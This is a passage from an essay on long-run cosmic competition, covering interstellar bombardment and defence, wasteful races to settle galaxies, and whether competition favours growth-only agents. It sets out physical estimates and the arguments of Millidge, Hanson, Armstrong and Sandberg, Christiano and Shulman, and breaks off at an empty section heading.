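Dispersal doesn't make bombardment impossible either. Suppose 30 billion joules per square metre, enough to vaporize about a metre of rock, would destroy a habitat. Sweeping that dose across the whole disc of the Milky Way would take 2 × 10⁵² joules, the total output of a galaxy's stars over about 70 million years. An attacker that expected to use the emptied galaxy for billions of years might consider this worthwhile. But if every habitat had 100 metres of rock as shielding, the sweep would take about 7 billion years of output.

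Habitats therefore need armour as well as movement, but the armour takes little material. A shell of rock 100 metres thick around a habitat 20 kilometres wide would weigh slightly more than Halley's comet. Millidge estimates that shielding a fixed target against a long, direct strike could take more than the mass of a star. Moving habitats would need less, because a beam that has to search a whole galaxy for them can spend very little time on each spot.

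### Can a defender push a projectile aside?

An iron projectile with a mass of 10⁹ kilograms would be about 60 metres across. At 90% of light speed, it would carry about 10²⁶ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in a third of a second. The anonymous critique objects that deflecting it would take much more than a nudge, since changing its sideways speed by 25 metres per second would require about 10²⁰ joules of laser energy. Even so, the attacker would have used a million times more energy than the defender.

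The critique's figure is probably much too high. A strong laser vaporizes the surface it hits, and the escaping vapour pushes the object the other way. *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (2016), a study of asteroid defence, assumes a push of 100 micronewtons per watt. At that rate, the same deflection would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules before losses, and the defender's advantage would be about 200 billion to one. Even with only the pressure of the light, the deflection would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules.

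The attacker also has to use more energy than the projectile carries. Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes to an educational film on interstellar war, describes an even faster missile with a mass of 300 kilograms and an antimatter rocket. Under its assumptions, each missile would need about 300,000 tonnes of antimatter. A Dyson swarm that catches 1% of its star's light would take a month to collect the energy needed to make that much. The attacker would use about nine million times the energy that the missile delivers. Launching projectiles with lasers, as Millidge suggests, should be much more efficient.

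These ratios leave out the difficulty of seeing the projectile in time. A projectile at 90% of light speed follows close behind its own light, so a defender who sees it one light-year away has only 40 days before it arrives. At 99% of light speed, the defender has less than four days. In either case, a laser beam takes about half of the remaining time to reach the projectile. The critique's figure of 25 metres per second assumes that the defender has 4,000 seconds to move the projectile 100 kilometres off course. Against a projectile at 90% of light speed, a laser beside the target would have that long only if the defender saw the projectile about 19 light-hours away, more than four times as far out as Neptune.

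Today's instruments would do far worse. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens*, estimates that a telescope like Hubble could detect a probe approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact, and expects that an attacker could make its projectiles much harder to see.

*Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) proposes detecting fast objects by looking for the microwaves left over from the Big Bang that they scatter as they travel. The scattering is strongest at speeds extremely close to that of light. At 90% of light speed, a projectile 60 metres across would scatter less than a watt.

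Gas would make the projectile much easier to see. Between galaxies, where there is about one particle in every 10 cubic metres, collisions would warm its front to around 20 degrees above absolute zero. In the denser gas inside a galaxy, they would heat it to around 1,200 kelvins. The projectile's high speed would also shift its light to shorter wavelengths, so to a defender straight ahead it would look like a 60-metre patch of a star slightly cooler than the Sun. A telescope 1 kilometre wide could collect more than a thousand photons a second from it at one light-year. This supports Millidge's view that detection favours the defender, at least once the projectile is inside the galaxy, although an attacker could reduce the glow by making the projectile narrower or slower.

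The attacker can also send more objects than the defender can handle. If the projectile breaks into a billion pieces of 1 kilogram, each is still as destructive as a very large nuclear bomb. Deflecting all the pieces takes no more energy in principle than deflecting the projectile whole, but the defender has to find, track and hit each one. Millidge imagines defences that engage hundreds or thousands of targets per second. At 1,000 per second, one laser station would need nearly 12 days to hit all the pieces of a single projectile, and decoys would add more targets.

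An attacker can erase the rest of the defender's advantage by timing its projectiles to arrive together. Suppose it puts 1% of its galaxy's output into projectiles for a million years and has them all arrive in the same year. There would be about 2.6 × 10²² of them, with a combined mass 13 times that of the Sun. If the defender had to use 10²⁰ joules on each projectile, it would need nearly 1% of its own galaxy's output during that year, or about three quarters if they all arrived within four days. At the much lower energy in the asteroid study, it would need less than a hundred-thousandth of its galaxy's output even over those four days. Nobody has tested either energy figure on a projectile moving at that speed.

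The defender would also need to have all those lasers before the attack and keep them working through the million uneventful years before it. Using the lasers for other purposes in peacetime would offset part of this burden, but an attacker with more energy than the defender could still overwhelm them. A reader of 80,000 Hours raised this case, asking about a civilization with a billion-year head start. Millidge avoids it by assuming that the two galaxies' energy supplies are within a factor of ten of each other.

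### What the defender has to keep paying for

Millidge recommends a network of sensors, overlapping laser batteries, reserves for retaliation, spare industry and, above all, dispersal and constant movement. He doesn't estimate the resources these would require, but rough figures are possible for most.

Sensors would use very little of a galaxy's resources. The sphere of thin gas and scattered stars around the Milky Way has a volume of about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ cubic light-years. Putting a billion-kilogram station in every cubic light-year would take a little more than twice the mass of the Earth. If each station ran on a million watts, together they would use less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output. Extending the network to a million light-years would take about twice the mass of Jupiter. Tracking activity inside the galaxy would require more computing, and perhaps more intrusion, since Millidge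 wants the defender to notice any appreciable amount of matter or energy an enemy might be using.

A reserve for retaliation could also require few resources. Korhonen argues that forces meant to retaliate between stars only have to survive and don't need to be on constant alert, because attacks take decades or centuries to arrive. He expects the fear of retaliation to discourage preventive attacks, since no attacker could be sure of destroying everything that might strike back. But the attacker can disperse too, which weakens the threat of retaliation as good shields do.

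Defending by movement takes little fuel between galaxies too. A habitat that changes speed by 1 metre per second will be about 160 billion kilometres from its expected position after 5 million years, roughly a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance. Millidge suggests changing orbits every few thousand years. A habitat that made this speed change every 5,000 years, using a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 3% of light speed, would burn about 2% of its mass in a billion years.

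The cost of leaving the stars for mobile habitats is harder to judge. Millidge regards fusing the stars' hydrogen in such habitats as less efficient than collecting starlight with a Dyson swarm. But a star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen while it shines steadily. Lifting the Sun's gas into space would take less than a thousandth of the energy that fusing all its hydrogen could release, so a civilization that could fuse the hydrogen itself might get several times as much energy from it and choose when to release it. Such a civilization might want to take its stars apart even if it had no enemies.

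The resources needed to defend a star system or a galaxy depend on whether small reactors can burn ordinary hydrogen, and nobody knows how to build one that does. Ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly even in the centre of the Sun, and experimental reactors use rarer forms. If small reactors can never burn the ordinary kind, a power that abandoned the stars for security would give up most of a galaxy's energy. A power facing that loss would probably keep its Dyson swarms and accept the risk of losing some of them.

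Dispersal also limits the size of minds, because it slows communication. Suppose a billion billion habitats shared the Milky Way's matter and spread out evenly through its disc. Each would have about as much mass as the Moon, and a message to the nearest neighbour would take a week. Nearly everything people do now, and much that they can't, would fit inside one habitat. But a civilization that wanted a single fast mind with the mass of a star would have to put it all in one place, where one successful attack could destroy it. Laser attacks come without warning, so the civilization couldn't wait until war began to scatter. How much a civilization loses by dispersing therefore depends heavily on whether very large minds are worth much more than the same resources divided among smaller ones.

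Millidge says a well-prepared defender would have to divert only a "relatively small fraction" of its total resources during a bombardment. He also says that survival comes at "steep costs", because the defender can never concentrate much in one fixed place or safely build around a star or the black hole at the centre of its galaxy. Both can be true, since a galaxy could use 1% of its energy for sensors and lasers and still lose, because of these restrictions, much more than 1% of what it could have done with the rest.

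Rob Wiblin (2026), who presented Millidge's analysis for 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic. He says the sensor network is "all very affordable" and that probably few of the universe's resources are wasted, because mature civilizations are so hard to dislodge. He is probably right about the sensors and about resources lost in war, but he doesn't count everything a civilization gives up to become hard to dislodge. He mentions that scattered habitats would be somewhat less energy-efficient than Dyson swarms, but not the loss of dense computing.

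### Why close neighbours pay more

Millidge chose two neighbouring galaxies to give the attacker a good chance, and he expects attacks over longer distances to become hopeless. But in a civilization of many powers, most neighbours would be much closer together than neighbouring galaxies are. Within one galaxy, he finds offence and defence "much more finely balanced", with only a small advantage for the defender.

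The table shows why for a habitat that changes speed by 1 metre per second just after the attacker last sees it. The attacker then sweeps the whole circle where the habitat could be, with the same dose as before. The fourth column gives the time this would take with the full output of one Sun-like star.

| Distance between rivals | Age of the attacker's information | How far the habitat has strayed | Time to sweep the circle | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
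|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Sun | 17 minutes | 1 km | under a billionth of a second | 55 seconds |
| 5 light-years | 10 years | 320,000 km | 25 seconds | 7 months |
| 10,000 light-years | 20,000 years | 630 million km | 3 years | 1,100 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 200,000 years | 280,000 years |

The energy needed for the sweep rises with the square of the distance. A power five light-years away could destroy a billion such habitats in about 800 years if it knew where each had been, or in 80,000 years if each had 100 metres of armour. To make the attacker spend a year on each unarmoured habitat, the habitats would have to change speed by about 1.1 kilometres per second every ten years. With the same fusion rocket, they would burn nearly two thirds of their mass in 90,000 years. Dodging an attacker in another galaxy takes almost no fuel, but dodging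 one at a neighbouring star can therefore take more than habitats can carry, unless they can refuel or be pushed by lasers.

*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, goes further and argues that the attacker wins in a war between star systems. A power could accelerate an asteroid or a small moon towards an enemy planet, and breaking it up would only send the same mass onwards in pieces. But the defender only needs to deflect the object. The essay's stronger argument is that an asteroid could carry its own lasers to attack whatever the defender sends, and they would need to hold out only until impact.

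Gwern also argues that retaliation may fail because the victim can't identify the attacker. A rock might come from the victim's own outer system, or from a third power's. This problem barely exists with only two galaxies, but it grows with the number of neighbours. If a power can't tell whom to punish, its reserve for retaliation deters nobody, and it has to put more resources into shields.

Gwern's examples are mostly planets, which can't dodge. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied the physical limits of future civilizations, agreed that planets are very vulnerable. He calculated that lasers powered by a Dyson sphere could vaporize them from many light-years away. But such lasers would be almost useless against spacecraft moving at random, since the attacker sees only where they were years ago.

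Sandberg thinks war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. Objects in Earth orbit are close together and endanger one another. Hitting someone on Mars is much harder, because a missile takes months to arrive and they can move away. As technology improves, whole star systems come within easy reach of each other, and he finds it hard to imagine several hostile parties sharing a system. A conflict across a galaxy might take too long to organize, though he isn't sure. He expects peace at the largest scales, because the expansion of the universe separates everyone.

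He also describes a tradeoff between information and energy. An attacker who knows exactly where a target is can use a narrow beam, while one who knows less has to destroy the whole surrounding region. The attacker in the table needs so much energy because it doesn't know which way the habitat went. A spy who learned the planned course changes would save the attacker most of that energy, so staying safe would also require secrecy. Secrets would be harder to keep among neighbours who trade and travel than between galaxies that exchange a message every few million years.

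Millidge doubts that many rivals would share a galaxy for long. When several colonizers reach a galaxy at about the same time, he expects short wars soon after settlement to decide which one keeps it, so most galaxies would end up with a single owner. Each owner would then need only the few resources for defence shown in the table's last row. If several powers did survive in one galaxy, they would have to defend themselves at the shorter distances, where the same level of safety takes much more.

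## Does a race to settle space burn what it is racing for?

Nobody owns most of the galaxies a civilization could reach, so powers that haven't agreed how to divide them may race to arrive first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models the colonists that such a race would eventually produce. Neither this paper nor Hanson's later essay on the subject estimates what fraction of the resources at stake the colonists would burn. Both are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, although the paper's title suggests that most would be burned.

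### How the fastest colonists take over

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty except for oases, such as stars. A seed is anything that can travel to an oasis and build a colony there. The colony grows and launches more seeds, and those that survive the trip build colonies at new oases. Technology no longer improves. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to the first seed to land.

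Suppose colonies at the front each founded two new colonies on average. Some could trade part of that surplus for speed, by leaving a little earlier or sending their seeds a little further, and still found at least one. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until no surplus is left, so at a stable front, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another. This can happen even if the first colonists don't care about speed. Hanson assumes only that colonists differ enough in what they want, are independent enough to act on it, and spread for long enough.

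The same condition determines how long they stay at each oasis. In a simplified version, a colony that has grown for s years can launch N(s) seeds, which travel at speed v, and only a tenth of them survive each stretch of L light-years. For one seed to survive, they must fly a distance of L log₁₀ N(s). Adding the time at the oasis to the time in flight gives the speed of the front, w:

1/w = s / (L log₁₀ N(s)) + 1/v

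The fastest colonists therefore leave when log₁₀ N(s)/s is highest. The table uses invented growth figures and assumes that L is 10 light-years and that seeds travel at half the speed of light.

| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown | Speed of the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 light-years | 8% of light speed |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 14% |
| 300 | 10 million | 70 light-years | 16% |
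| 400 | 100 million | 80 light-years | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 90 light-years | 8% |

Colonists who leave after 300 years win the race, although they launch only a hundredth of the seeds they could have launched by staying for 1,000. Those who stay 100 years longer than the winners fall 7,000 years behind over 10,000 light-years. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds face a constant risk in flight, colonists at the front leave only once their growth has started to slow. In the example, growth slows sharply after 300 years.

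They would also devote a great deal of resources to making seeds tougher. Under the same assumption, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, because either batch would deliver one survivor over the same distance.

### What the colonists leave behind

Most colonists eventually fall behind the front, where others have already taken many of the oases. They stay longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones. Some oases stay empty because colonists won't accept growth below a certain rate. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

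He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and gas. He suggests that a wave of colonists in a hurry could have passed through long ago and left them behind, if collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass takes too long to be worthwhile. If that is right, the race uses up whatever supports fast growth but leaves most of the energy a star will release over its lifetime, which is wasted only if nobody returns to collect it.

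A slower wave of colonists might come back for what the first wave left behind, but a wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed covers only about half as much space in the same time. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson suggests that some colonists might also stay behind. A lineage can divert a tiny share of its resources to them and still keep up with the front for a long time. Even if they stayed at only a few oases, they could later send out seeds and fill the surrounding region, making it "lively and full" instead of dead.

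Life at the front would still be hard. It would be "hardscrapple", meaning without luxuries, because colonists who spent much on anything except growth and travel would fall behind. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he doesn't claim that this future is likely.

### Why strong defences don't stop the race

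Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that even a moderately developed colony would take too many resources to conquer, but unsettled systems would lack that protection. A power that claims one from 1,000 light-years away would not see a rival's ship land there until 1,000 years later, which would give the rival plenty of time to build defences.

Good defences can also greatly increase the resources used in the race, because they make first possession permanent. Suppose a system can support its owner for a billion years. If conquest were easy and the first owner expected to lose the system after a million years, arriving first would secure only a thousandth of its value. If possession were permanent, the powers in Tullock's contest would use a thousand times as many resources on the race, although they would avoid using resources to fight over the system later.

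A central government could in principle punish colonists who disobeyed it. Hanson thinks this works only while the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, because later expeditions can then overtake the disobedient colonists with more resources and better technology. Once growth slows and a varied set of colonists is moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home have little effect on those at the front. He still expects some local cooperation. Groups of colonists might travel together in what he calls threads, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. They would then waste resources on competition only where one thread borders another.

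### Two players and a second galaxy

A small example from an online debate in 2026 shows how much a race might waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount c of its own half and receives a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. Player A ends up with

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

A benefits from burning more as long as the extra burning wins more of the second galaxy than it uses up of the first. A therefore stops when c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1. The players are identical, so each burns the same amount c, the condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, and c is 0.25. Together they burn half of the first galaxy and split the second evenly. They could have split it evenly without burning anything, and each would then have ended up with 1 galaxy instead of 0.75.

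This is Tullock's contest with a prize of one galaxy and a decisiveness, r, of 1. For other values of r, each player burns r/4 of a galaxy. If r is 0.1, the two players together burn 5% of the first galaxy, and if r is 2, they burn all of it. A race could therefore be very wasteful, but how wasteful depends on how much an extra unit of energy improves a player's chances, which is partly a matter of physics.

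The share lost also depends on how large the prize is compared with what the racers already own. Suppose the same players compete for 100 galaxies with r at 0.1. Each would like to burn 2.5 galaxies but has only half of one, so they burn everything they own. That destroys the whole first galaxy but only about 1% of all 101. Because racers can't burn more than they hold, even a reckless race destroys only the base if they can reach everything from a small one. The losses are much greater if each new galaxy becomes the base for the next race. If racers burned half of every galaxy to reach the next one, they would lose about half of everything.

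### Reaching every galaxy from one star

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that the base could be extremely small. In their scheme, a civilization could take Mercury apart, turn it into a Dyson swarm, and use the swarm's power to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The launchers stay at home, which saves most of the fuel.

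| Rocket used for braking | Speed | Launch mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time the Sun needs to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the system wastes five sixths of the Sun's energy, and that two probes are sent to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest to allow for losses on the way. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion version would take 11,400 years. In that time the Sun gives off only about a millionth of the energy it will emit over its lifetime.

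*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay, argues that this plan does not account for refining materials and building infrastructure, and that no one is likely to take Mercury apart. These objections might matter a lot for who starts first, but they matter much less for the fraction of resources wasted, because the launches could take a thousand times as much energy and still use up very little.

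Armstrong and Sandberg also reply to Hanson. His selection process needs many generations of short hops, over which colonists can gradually become more hurried. If probes fly straight to their targets, no colony need be more than two steps from the original culture, which leaves little opportunity for such change. A very large L also makes the first term in the formula for the front's speed almost disappear, so colonists lose almost nothing by staying longer at each oasis.

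The disagreement is mainly about how far a seed can travel. In 2008 Hanson explicitly assumed that nobody will build one that can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of intergalactic dust implies that one in ten probes travelling at 99% of light speed would survive a trip of about 9 billion light-years. They call this estimate and the efficiency of the rockets the two weakest parts of their design. If there were ten times as much dust, getting one probe to the most distant galaxies would take about 700 trillion probes instead of about 30. Space inside a galaxy is much dustier, and they suggest that probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

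A range between the two would allow Hanson's process. If probes could travel only about ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies would keep finding new targets at the edge of their range, and each might burn part of its own galaxy to win them.

### What extra speed buys

Even if probes can reach everything, rivals might burn more and more energy to arrive first. The returns shrink quickly because nothing can travel faster than light. Launching a probe at 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy as launching the same mass at 99%, and saves about 900 years over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

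A probe that brakes with a rocket also needs more fuel to stop from a higher speed, and the launchers have to accelerate that fuel. The table extends Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation for a 30-gram payload with an antimatter rocket.

| Speed | Time to travel 100,000 light-years | Launch mass | Launch energy compared with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 111,111 years | 0.4 kg | 0.03 |
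| 99% | 101,010 years | 3.2 kg | 1 |
| 99.9% | 100,100 years | 24 kg | 27 |
| 99.99% | 100,010 years | 190 kg | 670 |

With fusion rockets, going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light would multiply the launch mass by nearly a million. A magnetic sail would avoid this problem if it worked at such speeds. Dust is a problem for any design, since each grain hits harder at higher speeds.

Diminishing returns don't prove that the racers would stop, though. If the first to arrive keeps everything, arriving an hour early is as good as arriving 1,000 years early, so each side just wants to be slightly faster than the other. The most wasteful contests are those, like this one, in which a slight lead decides the outcome.

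Luck would make speed less decisive. Over 100,000 light years, a ship at 99.99% of light speed arrives only 10 years after a beam of light would, so no rival that left at the same time and covered the same distance can beat it by more than that. If braking, finding a good asteroid and starting to build take an unpredictable number of decades, burning more energy to go faster barely changes the odds of settling first.

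Distance between powers also reduces what they can gain by racing. Suppose two powers 10,000 light-years apart start expanding at the same moment at 99% of light speed. Each gets the stars closer to it. If one of them switched to very nearly the speed of light, the border would move by only about 25 light-years along the straight line between them. The rest of the territory would go to the same owner whatever either side spent on speed. But two powers that live intermixed in one galaxy, as the players in the example might, are about equally far from every target in the next galaxy, so distance does not reduce what they can gain by racing there.

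The energy needed is small compared with a star's output. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 99.99% of light speed takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in a sixtieth of a second. In about 130 years, a Sun-like star gives off enough energy to send one such ship to every star in the Milky Way, ignoring losses.

Ships that refuel on the way are harder to judge. They could gather gas or stop at stars, grow in number as they travel, and settle a whole galaxy at once instead of spreading out from a single landing. But above about 87% of light speed, bringing a kilogram of stationary matter up to the ship's speed takes more energy than the kilogram contains. A race between such fleets could use up a lot of matter along the route, but nobody has worked out how much or whether the ships are practical.

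### How quickly can anyone burn a star?

Racers can use only the energy they release before the race ends. In 100,000 years, long enough for light to cross the Milky Way, the Sun gives off less than a hundred-millionth of the energy contained in its mass, and about a hundred-thousandth of the light it will give off in its lifetime. A power that used all its starlight on the race for 100,000 years would therefore keep nearly all of its resources.

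Races to settle other galaxies last much longer, and a star like the Sun gives off about a tenth of its lifetime's light in a billion years. But the ships are in flight for most of the race. If the first to land can hold a galaxy forever, ships that leave a million years after a rival's have little chance of winning the same target, so there is no point in launching more. The race could keep using resources for billions of years only if colonies kept coming within range of new targets, as they would if ships had to travel in short hops.

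All this assumes that stars release their energy slowly. *On Eating the Sun*, another online essay, argues that AI far more intelligent than humans would probably repurpose at least half of the Sun's mass-energy within the next 10,000 years, turning it into computers, other machinery and fuel. Lifting all of the Sun's gas into space using only its own light would take roughly 30 million years, so this schedule requires a faster source of power. A small reactor that burns ordinary hydrogen could provide it, if anyone could build one, because each load of gas could release enough energy to lift many more.

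Small black holes might convert matter into radiation even more completely, if anyone could make and feed them. With such technology, a power could burn a large part of a star in time to affect the race, so heavy losses would be possible. But the ability to burn fuel quickly isn't a reason to do so, and the power might prefer to store the fuel, since it would be just as useful after the race as during it.

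### Sending more ships instead of faster ones

Powers could have a reason to spend more resources on extra ships. If several powers reach a system at about the same time, the one with the larger fleet might win the fight for it, and fleet size, unlike speed, has no obvious limit. Total spending could then be large even if a single probe takes few resources, because each side would keep adding ships until another one was no longer worth the resources it required.

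Suppose two powers fight over a system worth all the light its Sun-like star will ever give off, and r is only 0.1. Each would be willing to spend 2.5% of that energy, which could accelerate about 5 × 10¹⁸ ships of 1,000 tonnes to 99% of light speed. Together, the ships would weigh nearly as much as the Earth. But a power that relied on the light of one similar star would collect only enough energy in 100,000 years to launch about 1/2,500 of this fleet.

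A head start would make large fleets less useful. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury could be turned into a Dyson swarm in 31 years, so a power that reaches a star a century before its rivals might already have most of the star's output available for defence. Additional ships would then matter mainly where rivals arrive at nearly the same time. Such ties would be rare between distant powers, since most targets are clearly closer to one of them, but could be common between powers that share a galaxy.

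No one has modelled these battles well enough to estimate r. One participant in the 2026 debate used to think Hanson was probably right but, after looking into the matter, lowered the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources to about 30%. The participant did not go lower partly because of possible fights over newly settled systems.

Even that may be too high for a race within one galaxy. Racers would waste most of the galaxy's resources only if sending more ships kept winning them more systems and they could release a star's energy within thousands of years instead of billions. Without that faster release, they would run out of available energy long before they stopped having reason to spend more. A race between galaxies could be similarly wasteful using ordinary starlight, but only if probes had to travel in many short hops rather than one or two long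 ones.

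## Does competition favor agents that want only security and growth?

Even a race that uses almost no resources determines who owns the stars afterwards, and the winners may not do anything good with them. Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways this could happen. Both involve uploads (human minds running as software), and neither requires a war or a fall in output.

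In the first scenario, uploads replace their own mental skills with rented standard modules that are better at tasks such as arithmetic or project planning, until little of the original mind is left. If the most efficient combination of modules isn't conscious, the economy keeps growing with nobody in it whose welfare matters. In the second, the minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People joke, dance and make art partly because these habits helped their ancestors to survive or to show off skills that were hard to fake. If uploads can prove the same skills with fewer resources by using a certificate, or if endless repetitive work earns more, most uploads will eventually be ones that don't do these things.

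Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a world like this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Farming made possible the societies where nearly everyone now lives, and most people alive today are richer and live longer than almost anyone before them.

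### Why selection looks weak today

Modern countries do many things that should put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it could make them more competitive. Hanson, in *the past and future of good and evil*, suggests that selection among cultures has been weak for a few centuries, and that wealth, health and peace have let people indulge moral preferences closer to those of foragers than to those of farmers.

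Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. First, if there is a limit to how much wealth a given stock of resources can yield, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back towards subsistence. Second, no practice has long enough to take over while technology keeps changing, because a practice that works with one generation of technology may be useless with the next. Once technology stops changing, selection can favor the same practices for as long as competition lasts. Technological maturity would therefore end the need to spend resources on keeping up in research, but it could make this second kind of loss worse.

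### Waste that nobody wants and waste that somebody does

Carlsmith thinks writers on competition often confuse waste that everyone would like to avoid with the disadvantage that good values may have against rivals such as "locusts". An agreement can prevent the waste but can't remove the disadvantage, because locusts are willing to burn galaxies for growth.

He thinks agreements couldn't stop arms races with locusts either, because locusts "just love weapons". That seems right only for an agent that values weapons in themselves. An agent that values only growth gains nothing from a missile that will never conquer anything, and it might well agree to limit missiles if its neighbours did the same. Such an agreement could let the neighbours spend less on security, but it wouldn't save any galaxies the locust already holds.

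Carlsmith admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, since he chose the one rival that wants exactly what everyone else would agree to avoid. The process that produces future competitors may never produce a pure locust. But he thinks there is some pressure in that direction, because an agent that starts to value power for its own sake, and not as a means to other things, may gain a small advantage over one that doesn't, and this could happen repeatedly.

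### Copying the winner

Optimists usually argue that agents with good values can do whatever their rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies this idea to competition between humans and AI systems with different aims. He assumes that however such an AI might gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could gain about as much by an analogous method. The influence must be flexible, so its holders can later use it for whatever they decide they want.

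The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Similarly, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people can compete exactly as a paperclip maximizer would and start behaving differently only at the end. If agents with good values begin with 30% of all resources, the assumption implies that they end with about 30% of whatever competition leaves, but it doesn't limit how much competition uses up.

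Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, or spend resources on stopping their own values from drifting.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Agents that never stop to reflect may get ahead, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

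How serious these handicaps are depends mostly on whether they compound. Suppose two groups each begin with half of all resources, and one has a handicap.

| Handicap | Share after 100 periods | Share after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A single loss of 40% of its starting resources | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Its rival's holdings grow 1% more each period | 27% | 0.005% |

A refuge for ten billion biological humans takes about the same resources whether its owners hold one galaxy or a thousand, so it belongs nearer the second row. Refusing to lie or steal is a disadvantage in every dealing, so it belongs in the third row, unless being trustworthy attracts enough partners to make up for it.

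Christiano argues that caring less about the distant future belongs in the second row. People who spend more on the present will have less influence later, but this gives their rivals a one-time advantage, and those who care about the long run can still keep pace. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano himself worries that people will hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seems like a good idea at the time. These mistakes are most likely while AI is new. They should be rare by technological maturity, but the shares may already be settled by then.

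### How far behind would a kinder civilization fall?

Carl Shulman analyzed the case of space colonization in 2012. Assadi believes this was the first argument of its kind. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can.

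Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well. They can spread at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start using resources for happy lives. Their probes only have to carry an extra instruction to do this. The probes already need enormous amounts of data for navigation and construction, so the instruction might increase their stored data by one part in a billion. Most of a probe's mass is fuel and machinery, so Shulman estimated that the probes would be slower by perhaps one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

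At close to the speed of light, that is a delay of about four days. Shulman calls it negligible compared with random variation along the way, such as collisions and the uneven spacing of stars. His argument depends on that randomness, because if both ships always arrived on schedule and strong defences let whoever lands first keep a galaxy for good, the Locusts would arrive four days earlier and win every galaxy. The table assumes that the gap between the two arrivals varies randomly with a standard deviation of 100 years.

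| Loss of speed | Delay over 10 billion light-years | Eudaimonians' chance of arriving first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 4 days | 50% |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 years | 46% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 100 years | 16% |
| 1 part in 10 million | 1,000 years | almost none |

Shulman's figure could therefore be a thousand times too low without changing much. The Eudaimonians can also shrink the extra payload by telling their probes to obey orders sent later.

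A late start is much more dangerous than a heavier probe. Spending a century discussing whether to expand hurts a civilization as much as losing a hundred-millionth of its probes' speed, and after a thousand years of discussion it would lose nearly every galaxy that a rival was also aiming for. It could launch first and send its conclusions later, but only if it trusted its probes to obey a message that might reach them billions of years after launch.

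Shulman's argument also depends on the universe being finite, at least for practical purposes. If unclaimed galaxies continued forever in every direction, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive, because over a trillion trillion light-years the faster civilization would surround the slower one. But cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends long before that. This limit also gives the Eudaimonians a natural time to stop burning resources for speed. They gain less from faster probes as the remaining targets run out, and they have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reach.

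Hanson replied that this would take great foresight and self-control, since the Eudaimonians would have to compete as aggressively as anyone and still remember to stop. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Probes can store several copies of their instructions and compare them, which makes harmful mutations far rarer than in living things. Shulman's answer is less convincing if colonies spread by many short hops, as in Hanson's frontier model.

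Even if Shulman is right about everything, the Locusts still get half the universe. He estimates that an even split without any waste could be half as good as a universe owned entirely by the Eudaimonians.

### Can a power with strong defences ignore its competitors?

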